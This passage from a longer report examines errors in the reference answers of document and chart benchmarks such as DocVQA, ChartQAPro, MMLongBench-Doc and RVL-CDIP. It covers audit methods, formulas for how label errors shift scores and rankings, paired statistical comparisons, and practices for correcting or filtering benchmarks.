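*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, by the DatologyAI Team, audits most of the benchmarks discussed so far. The team first selected every item that all 27 of its small models got wrong. It then gave GPT-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model, the image, question and reference answer, and asked whether the reference was wrong, the question ambiguous or the image too low in resolution. It removed every item with any of these faults.

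| Benchmark | Items | Failed by all 27 models | Removed | Share of all items | Share of unanimous failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 5,349 | 6 | 2 | 0.04% | 33% |
| InfographicVQA | 2,801 | 37 | 12 | 0.4% | 32% |
| CharXiv, descriptive | 4,000 | 37 | 17 | 0.4% | 46% |
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 57 | 36 | 1.4% | 63% |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 1,000 | 69 | 23 | 2.3% | 33% |
| OCRBench v2 | 10,000 | 1,360 | 533 | 5.3% | 39% |
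| OCR-VQA | 100,424 | 6,068 | 5,531 | 5.5% | 91% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2% | 48% |

The removal rates are not error rates for the whole benchmarks, because the judge saw only items that all 27 models were marked wrong on. On DocVQA it checked six questions out of 5,349, so this method could not have found an error rate above 0.11%. A model can match a faulty reference by making the same mistake as the annotator. If each of the 27 models independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the audit would miss the error 94% of the time.

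This also makes benchmarks hard to compare. ChartQAPro's questions are difficult for small models, so the judge examined 36% of them, compared with 2% of ChartQA's. Some of the difference between 17.2% and 1.4% therefore reflects how many items the judge checked. The same applies to OCRBench v2, which includes tasks on which even GPT-4o scored close to zero.

The judge may also have removed sound items. The team told it to mark a reference as invalid when in doubt, because they had plenty of items and preferred losing a good question to keeping a bad one. They also told it that no "current state-of-the-art models" had answered the question correctly, although the models had at most about 10 billion parameters. This probably made the judge too ready to reject the reference. The instructions also counted a question as faulty if the reference accepted only one of several valid phrasings, so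 some removals may reflect the wording problem that string-matching rules create.

The 17.2% figure for ChartQAPro needs particular caution. Seven of the paper's authors, all with expertise in visualisation, reviewed the questions before release. The published instructions to the judge mention an image, a question and a reference answer, but not the earlier exchanges on which the benchmark's 311 conversational questions depend. If the judge saw only the last question in each exchange, it would have found many of these questions ambiguous. People would need to re-check a sample of the 335 removed items to estimate how many are faulty.

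Before releasing OCRBench v2, Fu and colleagues manually reviewed the material from public datasets and corrected errors in about 1% of it. Some errors evidently remained, because *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026), a report on a family of OCR models, describes later corrections to wrong option labels in maths questions and to swapped values in forms. It also describes rewriting all 400 English field-extraction questions to name the fields a model has to return. A vague instruction affects every item that uses it, so counting only wrong answers would understate the problem.

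The last column of the table helps interpret a strong model's mistakes. When every model failed a ChartQA question, the judge found a fault in the question or its reference 63% of the time. For CharXiv's reasoning questions, the rate was 33%, and the judge considered the other 46 questions sound. Deleting every question that all current models fail would therefore remove twice as many good questions as bad ones from that part of CharXiv, and the good ones are the most likely to distinguish future models.

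### The 42% figure

According to the appendix of *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the audit removed 3,560 of 8,462 items (42.07%) from three sets of photographs that test spatial reasoning. The rates were 43.9% for driving scenes, 49.8% for video-monitoring images and 2.6% for RealWorldQA. The paper's introduction, however, gives 42% as the rate for the driving scenes, and this is the audit's most widely repeated figure.

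None of the three is a document or chart benchmark. The team blames the high rate mainly on low resolution, but it classed more of the removed items as ambiguous (3,285) than as too low in resolution (1,775). An item could have both faults.

The audit's combined rate for charts is 3.45%, or 423 items, of which 335 are from ChartQAPro. The rate for documents is 5.13%, but 5,531 of the 5,533 removed items are OCR-VQA questions about book covers, and the other two are from DocVQA. The published total leaves out OCRBench v2.

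### MMLongBench-Doc-V2: 106 changed annotations

Zhang began with questions that one document-reading system had answered confidently and for which it had scored zero. In many cases, the system's answer turned out to be at least as defensible as the reference. Zhang changed 106 of the 1,082 annotations, or 9.8%:

| Fault | Number | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 26 | The document gives a different answer |
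| Defective question | 19 | Wrong page or year, a typo or a false premise |
| Ambiguous question | 19 | Two readings are defensible, but the reference fits only one |
| Incomplete answer | 16 | The reference omits part of the answer or an equally correct form of it |
| Should be answerable | 14 | The reference is "Not answerable", but the document has an answer |
| Wrong file | 10 | The released PDF is a different document |
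| Should be unanswerable | 2 | The document doesn't support the recorded answer |

Only about a quarter of the changes corrected a plainly wrong answer to a sound question. In 38 cases Zhang changed the wording of the question, usually to state the meaning the annotator intended. One question appeared twice for the same document, once with the reference answer "46%" and once with "Not answerable", although the document gives the answer on page 97.

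Zhang acknowledges that 9.8% is not an overall error rate. Errors are likely to be concentrated in the system's confident failures, so the rate among the remaining questions is probably lower, but nobody has measured it with a random sample. The count could also be too low. On about 95 counting or listing questions, a capable system disagreed with the reference and Zhang could not prove the reference wrong. If all of these were faulty, the total would rise to about 201, or 18.6%, before anyone had checked the rest of the benchmark.

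Zhang works for PageIndex, a company that develops document question-answering systems, and so had a commercial reason to prefer corrections that helped such systems. Zhang published the page or calculation behind most changes, which reduces this concern because readers can check those changes. It doesn't reveal errors that Zhang's method missed.

### "0" or "Not answerable"?

The same benchmark was inconsistent about things that don't appear in a document. If a question asks how many cats are in a photograph that has none, the answer could be "0", or "Not answerable" if the benchmark's makers think the question assumes there are cats. Among the 287 original questions beginning "how many", 14 had the reference "0" for something absent and 56 had "Not answerable". Some questions in the two groups had almost identical wording.

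For one brochure, the reference answer to a question about the number of dogs and cats on page 17 was zero for each, but the reference answer to a question about people wearing sunglasses on page 5 was "Not answerable". A model that answered "0" to both questions, or declined both, would get one right and one wrong. This inconsistency matters more on this benchmark than on most because the benchmark includes unanswerable questions to catch models that invent answers.

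Zhang accepted both "0" and "Not answerable" where the page or picture named in the question exists and clearly does not contain the thing asked about. For example, "0 bicycles" is a correct reading of a street photograph with three cars, a truck and no bicycle. A question about pages 400 to 640 of a shorter document does not qualify, because the pages are missing and "0" would wrongly imply that someone had looked at them. Zhang reviewed all 208 questions with the reference "Not answerable" and changed only 14 in this way. Most of the unanswerable questions were therefore sound, and accepting "0" for all of them would have given credit for wrong answers.

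### Audits that did not start from models' mistakes

Checking items regardless of how models answered them gives a better estimate of the overall error rate. The largest such audit of documents, from 2023, covers RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages that models sort into 16 types, such as letters, memos and invoices. The pages come from a tobacco-industry archive that is now part of the library DocVQA drew its documents from.

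In *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP*, Larson, Lim and Leach (2023) checked 16,000 of RVL-CDIP's 40,000 test pages by hand, 1,000 from each category. They found that 4.2% had the wrong label and another 3.9% fitted no category clearly, for a total error rate of 8.1%. The rate ranged from 1.6% for résumés to 16.9% for letters, and more than half of the pages wrongly labelled as letters were memos. A further 1.7% of pages fitted two or more categories.

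Some of these errors depend on how the researchers defined the categories. RVL-CDIP came without category definitions, so Larson and colleagues wrote their own after studying a sample of the training pages. They found cheques under both "budget" and "invoice" and decided that cheques belonged under "budget", so every cheque labelled "invoice" counted as an error. Cheques made up 3.8% of the invoices they reviewed while writing the definitions, and they later found an error rate of 11.0% for invoices, so the decision about cheques may account for about a third of that rate.

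The best model at the time matched RVL-CDIP's labels on 97.12% of the test pages. If 8.1% of the labels were faulty, the model must have given the same faulty label as the benchmark on at least 5.2% of the pages. It could have learned to reproduce these errors from the training data, which contained similar ones. Images reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE", for instance, are mostly labelled "advertisement", and at least one model learned to classify them that way.

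The training and test splits overlap, so a model that remembers a wrongly labelled training page can get credit for repeating the error on a duplicate in the test split. Larson and colleagues paired each test page with the most similar training page in its category, then sorted 1,086 of the closer pairs by hand. Among pairs above the median similarity, 64.1% were duplicates or used the same template. Half of all pairs are above the median, so at least 32% of the test pages had a duplicate or shared a template with a training page.

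RVL-CDIP's 8.1% label error rate is weak evidence about DocVQA's error rate, although the pages come from the same library. Classifying a page as a letter or a memo often takes judgement, while reading the date printed on it usually doesn't. The audit is better evidence that models can score higher than they would by labelling every page correctly.

*VL-DocIR* (2026) reports a more recent audit of this kind, for a benchmark that tests whether systems can find the pages needed to answer a query. The researchers checked 800 entries covering every combination of document source and type of evidence, and found a fault in 54 (6.75%). Most of these entries listed the wrong pages or an unnecessary one. The rate was 11.5% for queries that need evidence from several documents and about 5% for the others, which suggests that references become less reliable as annotators have to combine more information.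 The audit included similar numbers of common and rare types of entry, so 6.75% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark either.

### Why audits often start from strong models' failures

When wrong references are rare, checking the items a model fails can find them faster than checking a random sample. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong references. A model answers 941 of the other 970 correctly. On the 30 with wrong references, it gives the true answer to 27 and is marked wrong, and it makes the same mistake as the annotator on three and is marked right. Its official score is 94.4%, with 56 recorded failures. Checking those 56 items would find 27 of the 30 wrong references, while checking 56 random items would find about two.

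A weaker model is much less helpful. If it answered only 70% of the sound items correctly, it would have more than 300 recorded failures, and more than 90% of them would be its own mistakes.

*AtomCite* (2026) found that how often a disputed label was wrong depended on which system disagreed with it. The study compared a dataset's labels with the verdicts of AtomCite, a system that checks whether a cited page supports a claim, and of two simpler systems. Two people then judged the disputed cases without seeing the labels or the systems' verdicts. The label was wrong in 72.9% of cases where AtomCite disagreed with it, and in 2.3% of cases where only a simpler system did. These figures exclude cases on which the two people disagreed.

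However, this method favours the model whose failures the auditors examine. In the example, suppose Model B is exactly as accurate as Model A but repeats the annotator's mistake on three different faulty items. Both models start at 94.4%. The auditors check Model A's failures and correct 27 references, which raises Model A to 97.1%. They don't check the three faulty items on which Model A got credit, so Model A keeps those points and Model B, which answered them correctly, still gets none. Model B also loses credit for its own three mistakes and ends at 96.5%. With all 30 references corrected, both would score 96.8%.

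Ambiguous questions can increase this advantage. An auditor who starts with one model's answer sees the best case for that model's reading of the question and may add that answer to the accepted ones without looking for readings that another model might have chosen.

The advantage is greater still when a company removes its own system's failures from the score. In *DocVQA Benchmark*, a post on its document-extraction product, LandingAI reports 99.16% accuracy on the validation questions (5,286 of 5,331). It excluded 18 questions that its system got wrong, calling their reference answers "questionable". Counting them as failures lowers the accuracy to 98.8%. LandingAI also listed the other 45 failures and attributed only 18 of them to its parser, for misreading the page (13) or missing the information (5). It attributed the rest to the language model that answered the questions, or to questions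 about layout that it considered outside a parser's purpose.

LandingAI was explaining its own errors and had an interest in blaming the dataset. If it is right about all 18 questions, the DatBench audit missed at least 12 of them. DatBench used the same 5,349 validation questions, and its 27 models unanimously failed only six, so some small model must have matched the reference answer on at least 12 of LandingAI's 18. The small models may also have matched those references because the references were correct.

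Even 18 faulty references would be only 0.34% of the validation questions. At the same rate in the test split, faulty references would account for about a tenth of the 2.9 points between DocVQA's best score and 100. The true rate could be higher, since LandingAI examined only the questions its own system got wrong.

Auditors can reduce the advantage to any one model by using results from many systems to choose which references to check. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for annotation and scoring errors in *ParseBench-2*, a test of document parsing, by reviewing every parser's lowest-scoring pages in at least three rounds. A reference that unfairly penalised only one parser would probably be noticed this way, but the review can still miss an error that all the parsers repeat. They also used leading AI models to propose corrections to the references, which people then reviewed, so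 a mistake that those models share with the parsers could survive every round.

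## What a leaderboard ranking can and cannot show

When Model A is one point above Model B on a leaderboard, A may be better at reading documents. The gap could also come from wrong reference answers, the choice of questions, or differences in how the two developers ran the test.

### How label errors change a score

Let e be the share of a benchmark's items with a wrong reference answer. Let a be a model's accuracy on the other items, and let g be the share of wrong reference answers that the model happens to match. With right-or-wrong marking, the expected score is:

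score = a(1 − e) + ge

A model that always gives the true answer has a = 1 and g = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If 3% of the labels are wrong, it scores 97%. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels, and one that had memorised the whole answer key would score 100%.

If a model's score is higher than the share of test labels that are correct, the model must be repeating some of the wrong labels, and the score sets a minimum on how many. This has happened on RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting pages into categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a check of all 400,000 pages that took a team about two years. In the test split, 3,677 of the 40,000 pages (9.2%) belonged in a different category or fitted none. A perfect classifier that never repeated a wrong label would score 90.8%, but the best published score is 98.8%. To reach that score, even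 a model that was right on every correctly labeled page would have to repeat the wrong label on about 87% of the mislabeled ones.

Label errors also lower the scores of accurate models more than those of weak ones. The loss is e(a − g), where e is the share of labels that are wrong, a is the model's accuracy when labels are correct, and g is how often its answers match the wrong labels. If 3% of labels are wrong and the model never matches them, a model with 99% accuracy loses about 3 points and one with 60% accuracy loses 1.8. Zhang notes that, from the outside, this loss looks the same as a limit on the models' ability. In the original MMLongBench-Doc, no answer to six of the questions could earn credit, because the scoring program could not read the reference answer in the format the benchmark specified.

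Label errors can change the order of models on a leaderboard only if the models match wrong labels at different rates. If every model matched them at the same rate, the errors would only shrink the gaps between scores slightly.

### How the weaker model can come first

Suppose 3% of a benchmark's labels are wrong. Model A gets 99% of the correctly labeled items right and never matches a wrong label. Model B gets 98% of the correctly labeled items right and matches 40% of the wrong labels.

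| | a | g | Points from sound items | Points from faulty items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 0 | 96.03 | 0 | 96.03 |
| Model B | 0.98 | 0.4 | 95.06 | 1.20 | 96.26 |

B scores 0.23 points higher than A. In general, B overtakes A when its lead on wrongly labelled items, (g of B − g of A) × e, exceeds A's lead on correctly labelled items, (a of A − a of B) × (1 − e). In this example, B overtakes A if its g is above about 0.32.

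The scores also don't show how much worse B is. Whenever B matches a wrong label, its answer is wrong, so B can be right on at most 60% of the faulty items. If A is right on 99% of those items too, its true accuracy on the whole test is 99.0%, while B's is at most 96.9%.

B could match wrong labels by learning the annotators' habits from the training split. Larson and Leach measured this on the 1,166 test pages they had relabeled. LayoutLMv3, a model that uses a page's text, layout and image, predicted the old label on 75.8% of them. A linear classifier that used only word frequencies did so on 56.8%.

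Some of what the models learned had nothing to do with the content of the page. Most RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification number stamped on during the tobacco litigation, and documents with neighbouring numbers tend to be in the same category. A classifier given only features of these stamps was right 69% of the time. Erasing the stamps lowered the accuracy of image-only models by 12 to 18 points on pages that fitted no category, fitted several or were in doubt, but by only 2 to 4 points on the rest. The models had used the stamps mainly to reproduce labels that the page content did not support.

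Leaked answers would have a similar effect, since a model trained on them would reproduce nearly all the wrong ones. Near-copies of test pages in the training data are a milder form of leak. Larson and Leach found near-copies of 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages. Without those pages, models trained on the benchmark scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower. The scores of image models that had never trained on it changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, so the remaining pages were not simply harder.

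B might also make the same slip as the annotator, for example by reading a value from the next row of a table.

The formula assumes that each question has one true answer, that each response is marked either right or wrong, and that the scoring rule never rejects a correct answer for its wording. Ambiguous questions violate the first assumption, and ANLS violates the second because it gives partial credit. The formula also uses a single g for all label errors, although a model may be more likely to repeat some kinds than others. The 0.4 in the example is invented. RVL-CDIP's higher rates come from a task with vague categories, so models probably match a smaller share of wrong labels on questions about printed text.

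### Chance and paired comparisons

Even with perfect labels, a model's score would be slightly different if the benchmark's makers had chosen other questions. The standard error measures this variation. For a score p on n questions, it is √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]. At 93% on 1,000 questions, it is about 0.8 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points either way. If two models with scores near 93% had each answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 1.1 points, and a one-point lead would be very weak evidence that one model is better.

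Models on a leaderboard usually answer the same questions, which allows a more precise, paired comparison. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help separate them. Suppose that, of 1,000 questions, only model A is right on 25 and only model B is right on 15. A leads by 10 questions, or one percentage point. The standard error of that lead is √(25 + 15), or about 6.3 questions, so A is ahead by 1.6 standard errors. If the two models were equally good, one of them would lead by at least this much about 15% of the time.

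The same one-point lead would be more convincing if the models disagreed less often. If A alone were right on 12 questions and B alone on 2, the lead would be 2.7 standard errors. A reader who sees only the total scores can't tell these cases apart. A one-point lead is also stronger evidence on a larger test. If A alone were right on 200 of DocVQA's 5,188 test questions and B alone on 148, the lead would be about 2.8 standard errors.

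Scores can also vary between runs. In *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model*, Veselka (2026) found that the average score on five benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.33 points across three runs. A score on a single benchmark would usually vary more.

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error, but annotators who write the new questions in the same way will get about the same share of them wrong. In the example above, B's false lead of 0.23 points would be too small to distinguish from random error on 1,000 questions. On 100,000 questions, it would be about 2.7 standard errors even without pairing, so B would appear significantly better despite being the weaker model.

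Correcting the test set reversed a ranking on RVL-CDIP. LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8% on the 40,000 original test pages, and a linear classifier that combined word frequencies with ready-made image features scored 93.1%. That lead is about ten standard errors, too large to be explained by chance, but much of it came from repeating wrong labels. After Larson and Leach corrected the test labels and removed the pages without a clear category, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.6% and the linear classifier 94.8%. When they retrained both systems on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 led again, by 97.5% to 97.1%.

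### Different tests under the same name

A paired test is meaningful only if both models took the benchmark under the same conditions. Published scores can differ in the prompt, the tools the model may use, the image resolution, the amount of reasoning allowed, the judge, and the benchmark's split and version. Several of these can change a score by far more than one point. Changing the prompt more than halved Qwen2.5-VL's DocVQA score in tests by Ye and colleagues, and tools raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on CharXiv's reasoning questions by 9.4 points.

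Smaller choices in preparing the input also affect scores. Veselka added a page number before each page image when testing a model that had not been trained with page numbers. The model's scores on four tests with long visual inputs changed by −3.2 to +0.8 points.

For systems that read extracted text, the choice of OCR software can affect a benchmark score more than the choice of model. Larson and Leach trained the same four models on text from two OCR products, Amazon's Textract and the free program Tesseract. The models scored 4.1 to 8.3 points higher on RVL-CDIP with Textract, whereas the published improvements from one generation of LayoutLM to the next were 0.19 and 0.82 points. Of 23 papers that used separate OCR software for this benchmark, four did not clearly state which product they used, and none reported how accurate the extracted text was.

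Leaderboards that collect scores from developers often combine results measured under different conditions in one list. In November 2026, LLM Reference's *DocVQA* page ranked seven models under the heading ANLS. A small model from Liquid AI ranked first with 96.7, measured on the validation split with its reasoning mode on. An NVIDIA model ranked second with 94.4, graded by ChatGPT. The developers had reported all seven scores, and the page did not list the testing software for any of them. The 2.3-point gap between the top two could come from the models, the reasoning mode, the split or the grading method.

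A benchmark's name may not identify which version of the questions was used. MMLongBench-Doc now has three versions: the original, Zhang's revision, which changed 106 annotations, and a separate revision by Veselka, which changed 251 items and removed 16. Zhang also replaced string matching with a model judge, which gives the same system a higher score, and warns against comparing new scores with old ones.

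### What happened when researchers corrected the labels

There seems to be no public study that re-ranks models on corrected DocVQA or ChartQA labels. The closest evidence for questions about documents is Veselka's revision of MMLongBench-Doc, which includes scores for five models on both the original and revised versions.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 56.7 | 56.2 |
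| Qwen3-VL 32B, after Veselka's training | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 52.6 | 53.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, after Veselka's training | 46.8 | 47.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 40.8 | 41.4 |

The top two models swapped places, while the other three, separated by larger gaps, kept theirs. The swap is weak evidence about which model is better, because with just over 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the gap between the two models before or after the swap. Veselka also trained the smaller model and corrected the benchmark, so someone independent should check the result.

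RVL-CDIP allows a larger comparison, though it tests sorting pages rather than answering questions. Larson and Leach published accuracies for 15 systems, all trained on the original labels, on the test set before and after correction. Of the 105 pairs of systems, seven changed order and three were tied in one of the rankings, giving a Kendall's tau of about 0.84. The linear classifier with image features rose from fifth place to second, but the same five systems remained in the top five. All 15 scored above 88% before and after the correction, while the models that had never trained on the benchmark all scored below 79%.

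Correcting labels also changed the rankings little on a photograph benchmark. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) re-scored image classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that an earlier model had failed to recognise. About 32% of the images in that part had no correct label among the accepted answers. Even so, tau between the old and new rankings was 0.93, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

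The best model's score also changed little, rising from 64.3% to 65.3%, even though many of its answers were marked differently. It gained credit for 26% of the answers originally marked wrong and lost credit for 13% of those originally marked right. Guo attributes the lost credit to labels for objects that were not in the pictures. A score or ranking can therefore stay stable even when many answers have been marked incorrectly.

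*RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels for a set of yes/no questions about objects in photographs. Model order stayed roughly the same on precision and recall, but some InternVL2.5 models fell to the bottom of a ranking. The audit by Ye and colleagues, which re-marked answers without correcting any labels, found only two swaps between adjacently ranked models among the four it compared.

The clearest evidence that corrections can overturn a ranking comes from a different task, in which a system turns a question into a database query written in the language SQL. In January 2026, Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, reported a test of 16 systems on 100 randomly chosen items from a benchmark called BIRD. The researchers found that 48 of the items needed correction. After they fixed them, the systems moved by an average of five places:

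| System | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| CHESS | 7 | Joint 1 |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81% after the corrections. In most of the cases where the researchers corrected only the reference query, CHESS's original query had already been right. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had earned credit on two queries for leaving out the same keyword as the annotators.

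The original and corrected rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no association. The original ranking on the 100 items had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set of 1,534, so using a small sample had not by itself changed the order much.

Jin and Zhu give good evidence that the old ranking was unreliable, but weaker evidence for any system's new rank. On 100 items, a score of 62% has a standard error of nearly five points, so another sample might put several systems in a different order. The corrections also rewrote some of the questions, so the systems did not always answer the same questions before and after. When people corrected only the reference queries, the resulting ranking had a correlation of just 0.59 with the fully corrected one.

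### Why broad tiers survive and neighbouring places may not

The formula helps explain why corrections reordered the text-to-SQL systems much more than the others. The table shows the largest lead on correctly labeled items that label errors can reverse, given how much more often the weaker model matches wrong labels.

| Share of labels that are wrong | g higher by 0.2 | g higher by 0.4 | g higher by 1 (the maximum) |
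|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34% (the DocVQA questions LandingAI disputed) | 0.07 points | 0.14 points | 0.34 points |
| 1.4% (the ChartQA items removed from DatBench) | 0.28 | 0.57 | 1.4 |
| 3% (the invented example) | 0.62 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 9.2% (RVL-CDIP's test pages) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 48% (the text-to-SQL sample) | 18 | 37 | 92 |

The first two rates come from audits that checked only some of the items, so the true rates may be higher. If DocVQA's rate is close to 0.34%, label errors can reorder only models that are almost tied. DocVQA's top five models are within one point of each other, and the prompt and the wording of answers probably affect their order more than label errors do.

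Rankings based on large gaps are much more reliable. Without tools, Claude Mythos 5 scored 8.4 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on CharXiv's 1,000 reasoning questions. If 2.3% of the labels were wrong, which is the share that the DatBench audit removed, label errors could reverse a lead of at most about 2.4 points. The gap is also more than five standard errors, so the order of the two models is secure if Anthropic tested them under the same conditions.

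DatBench's filtering reversed the order of at least one close pair of models on charts. Qwen3-VL 4B led Qwen2.5-VL 7B by 3.4 points before filtering and trailed it by 0.3 points afterwards. Most of the removed items could be answered without seeing the image, so label errors were probably not the main cause of the reversal.

A benchmark can produce a stable ranking even if many of its questions are poor. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* points out that random subsets of a benchmark can often reproduce its ranking, although many individual questions don't reliably separate strong models from weak ones. If the models differ widely in ability, almost any set of questions will put them in roughly the right order.

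Even a large lead may not carry over to other documents. On RVL-CDIP's original test pages, the image model DiT scored 92.8%, while SigLIP 2, a general image model that had not been trained on the benchmark, scored 54.0%. Larson and Leach tested both on 1,002 mostly newer pages from other sources, where DiT scored 71.2% and SigLIP 2 scored 93.1%. The newer set favours general models somewhat, because it covers only 12 of the 16 categories and includes only clear examples of each. But DiT had the same advantage and still scored more than 20 points lower than on the original pages, so the original ranking would have misled a firm choosing a model for recent documents.

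## Correcting, filtering and replacing benchmarks

People who rely on a faulty or saturated benchmark can correct its reference answers, keep only the items that separate models well, or build a new test. These options solve different problems, and each has a drawback.

### Publishing a correction

Zhang's revision of MMLongBench-Doc is a good model of how to correct a benchmark. For each of the 106 changed annotations, Zhang published the old entry, the new one and, in all but 13 cases, a note quoting the page or showing the calculation, so readers can dispute the reasoning as well as the result. The release is labelled v2.0 and includes the original file for comparison. Anyone who finds another error can report it by naming the entry and the page that shows the error.

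A correction can be wrong too. One question asked for "another two companies" in a slide deck that listed only one more contact with a phone number. The reference answer was "Not answerable", and through two rounds of review it seemed that "none" should also count as correct. A simple program then counted the matching contacts and found one, so "none" was not accepted. Zhang recommends running such a check before accepting "none", because a reference that is too lenient causes no visible failure later.

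Two careful editors can also produce different benchmarks from the same test. Veselka, who revised the test separately, used software to flag 342 questions, reviewed each by hand and left 75 unchanged. Zhang removed all ten questions that were paired with the wrong document, while Veselka removed nine and changed the reference answer for the other to "Not answerable".

### Why old and new scores don't mix

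Suppose a system answered 600 of the original 1,082 questions correctly, for a score of 55.5%. Zhang's version has 1,071 questions. If the system had failed all 11 removed questions, its score would rise to 56.0%. If the corrections also changed 30 of its answers from wrong to right, it would score 58.8%. Another system that scored 57% on the new version would look better than the first system's old 55.5%, although it is weaker.

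A fair comparison of two systems needs results from both on the same version of the benchmark. Re-scoring saved answers is sometimes enough, but Zhang reworded 38 questions, and an answer to the old wording may not fit the new one. Getting an older system's answers to the reworded questions means running it again, which may be impossible if its developer has retired it.

Rescoring can also go wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined new versions of the scoring software for τ²-bench, a test of AI agents. An announced update to the banking tasks reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions and moved one model from ninth place to joint fifth. On the telecom tasks, a single check in the software lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points without producing an error message.

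*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test for detecting harmful add-ons to AI agents, requires a new release whenever a label is corrected and keeps the old release available and unchanged. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) gives each release a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Its leaderboard also records the exact model version and test date for every score. A hash would help testers distinguish Zhang's corrected file from the original. The two files have the same name and format, so old software can read the corrected one without changes, but a tester could easily confuse them.

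Researchers can ease the transition to a revised benchmark by publishing scores on both the original and the revision. *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) does this for MMLongBench-Doc and Veselka's revision of it. Guo recommends the same for image benchmarks.

### When a system's builder edits the test

Zhang, Veselka and OmniDocBench's maintainers all had a stake in systems of the kind their tests measure. An editor's conflict of interest can hurt rival developers, whose systems may have lost points because of faulty reference answers that the editor never checked.

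Publishing the evidence for each change doesn't solve this, but an outsider could quickly check a random sample of the references. If about 10% of the references were faulty, a sample of 300 questions would give the rate to within about 3.4 percentage points.

### How DatBench chooses items

DatBench, from *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, aims to reduce testing time as well as remove faulty items. One small reasoning model, Qwen3-VL 4B Thinking, took about 41 hours to run all the document items on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The DatologyAI Team removed faulty items and those that models could answer without the image, then kept the items on which success correlated most strongly with overall success.

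The measure is the point-biserial correlation, which compares the overall scores of models that got an item right with those of models that got it wrong:

r = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ s × √[p(1 − p)]

M₁ is the average overall score of the models that answered correctly, M₀ is the average for the rest, s is the standard deviation of all the overall scores, and p is the share of models that answered correctly.

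Suppose five models have overall scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, so s is 14.1. Only the best two answer the first item correctly. Those two models average 75 overall and the other three average 50, so r = 25 ÷ 14.1 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.87.

| Item | Overall scores of the models that got it right | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70, 80 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 40, 60, 80 | 0 |
| 4 | 40, 50 | −0.87 |
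| 5 | None | Undefined |

The team would choose item 1 first and item 4 last. Item 4 may have a wrong reference answer that the weaker models happen to match, or it may have leaked into their training data. Item 5 does not help distinguish these five models.

The team defines a benchmark's total discriminating power as the sum of r over its items. In the example, items 1 and 2 add up to 1.57, but the whole set adds up to 0.71 because item 4 cancels item 1. On the document items, the best 40% supplied about 90% of the full set's total, and a random 40% supplied less than half as much. Across DatBench's nine categories, the smaller sets made testing 13 times faster on average.

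The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the team chose items for their high r and then measured success by adding up r, apparently for the same 27 models. With so few models, the correlation for an item unrelated to ability has a standard error of about 0.2, so some useless items will look good by chance. The models are also less varied than a sample of 27 might be, since 21 of them belong to the Qwen and InternVL families. A stronger test would choose items using some model families and measure the result on others.

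### Small models and frontier models

DatBench's questions were selected using only small models. A question that separates a model scoring 40% from one scoring 80% may be one that every leading model answers correctly, in which case it would not help rank the leading models. The DatBench paper acknowledges that the most useful questions will probably be different for larger models.

The small reasoning models also scored about 48% lower on documents, in relative terms, than matching models that answered directly, partly because they got stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. The team limited every answer to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have made this worse. Some items may therefore have high correlations because they expose a fault that current leading models don't share.

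DatBench reserves up to 20% of each subset for items that all 27 models failed but the judge, GPT-5.2, found sound, to leave room for stronger models. The published counts leave at most 470 such items for charts, 358 of them from ChartQAPro, but only four from DocVQA. The quality of the reserved items also depends heavily on GPT-5.2's accuracy. If it missed one faulty chart item for every five it removed, about 85 of the 470 (18%) would be faulty.

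The reserve keeps the test from being trivially easy, but it doesn't show that the items separate leading models. On a 1,000-item subset, a model that had mastered everything else could gain points on at most 200 questions, which weren't chosen for their ability to rank strong models. DatBench is better suited to comparing versions of a small model during training. The team suggests recalculating the selection as models improve, but scores on each new version couldn't be compared with earlier ones.

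### Chartography: professional charts with their own tolerances

For *Chartography*, Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026) asked doctors, engineers, scientists and financial professionals for questions like those they answer at work. Each expert supplied a chart, a question, an answer and a worked solution listing every value read and every calculation. If the answer was a visual estimate, the expert also gave an acceptable range. Three other experts then checked each task, and the researchers kept it only if at least one frontier model failed it.

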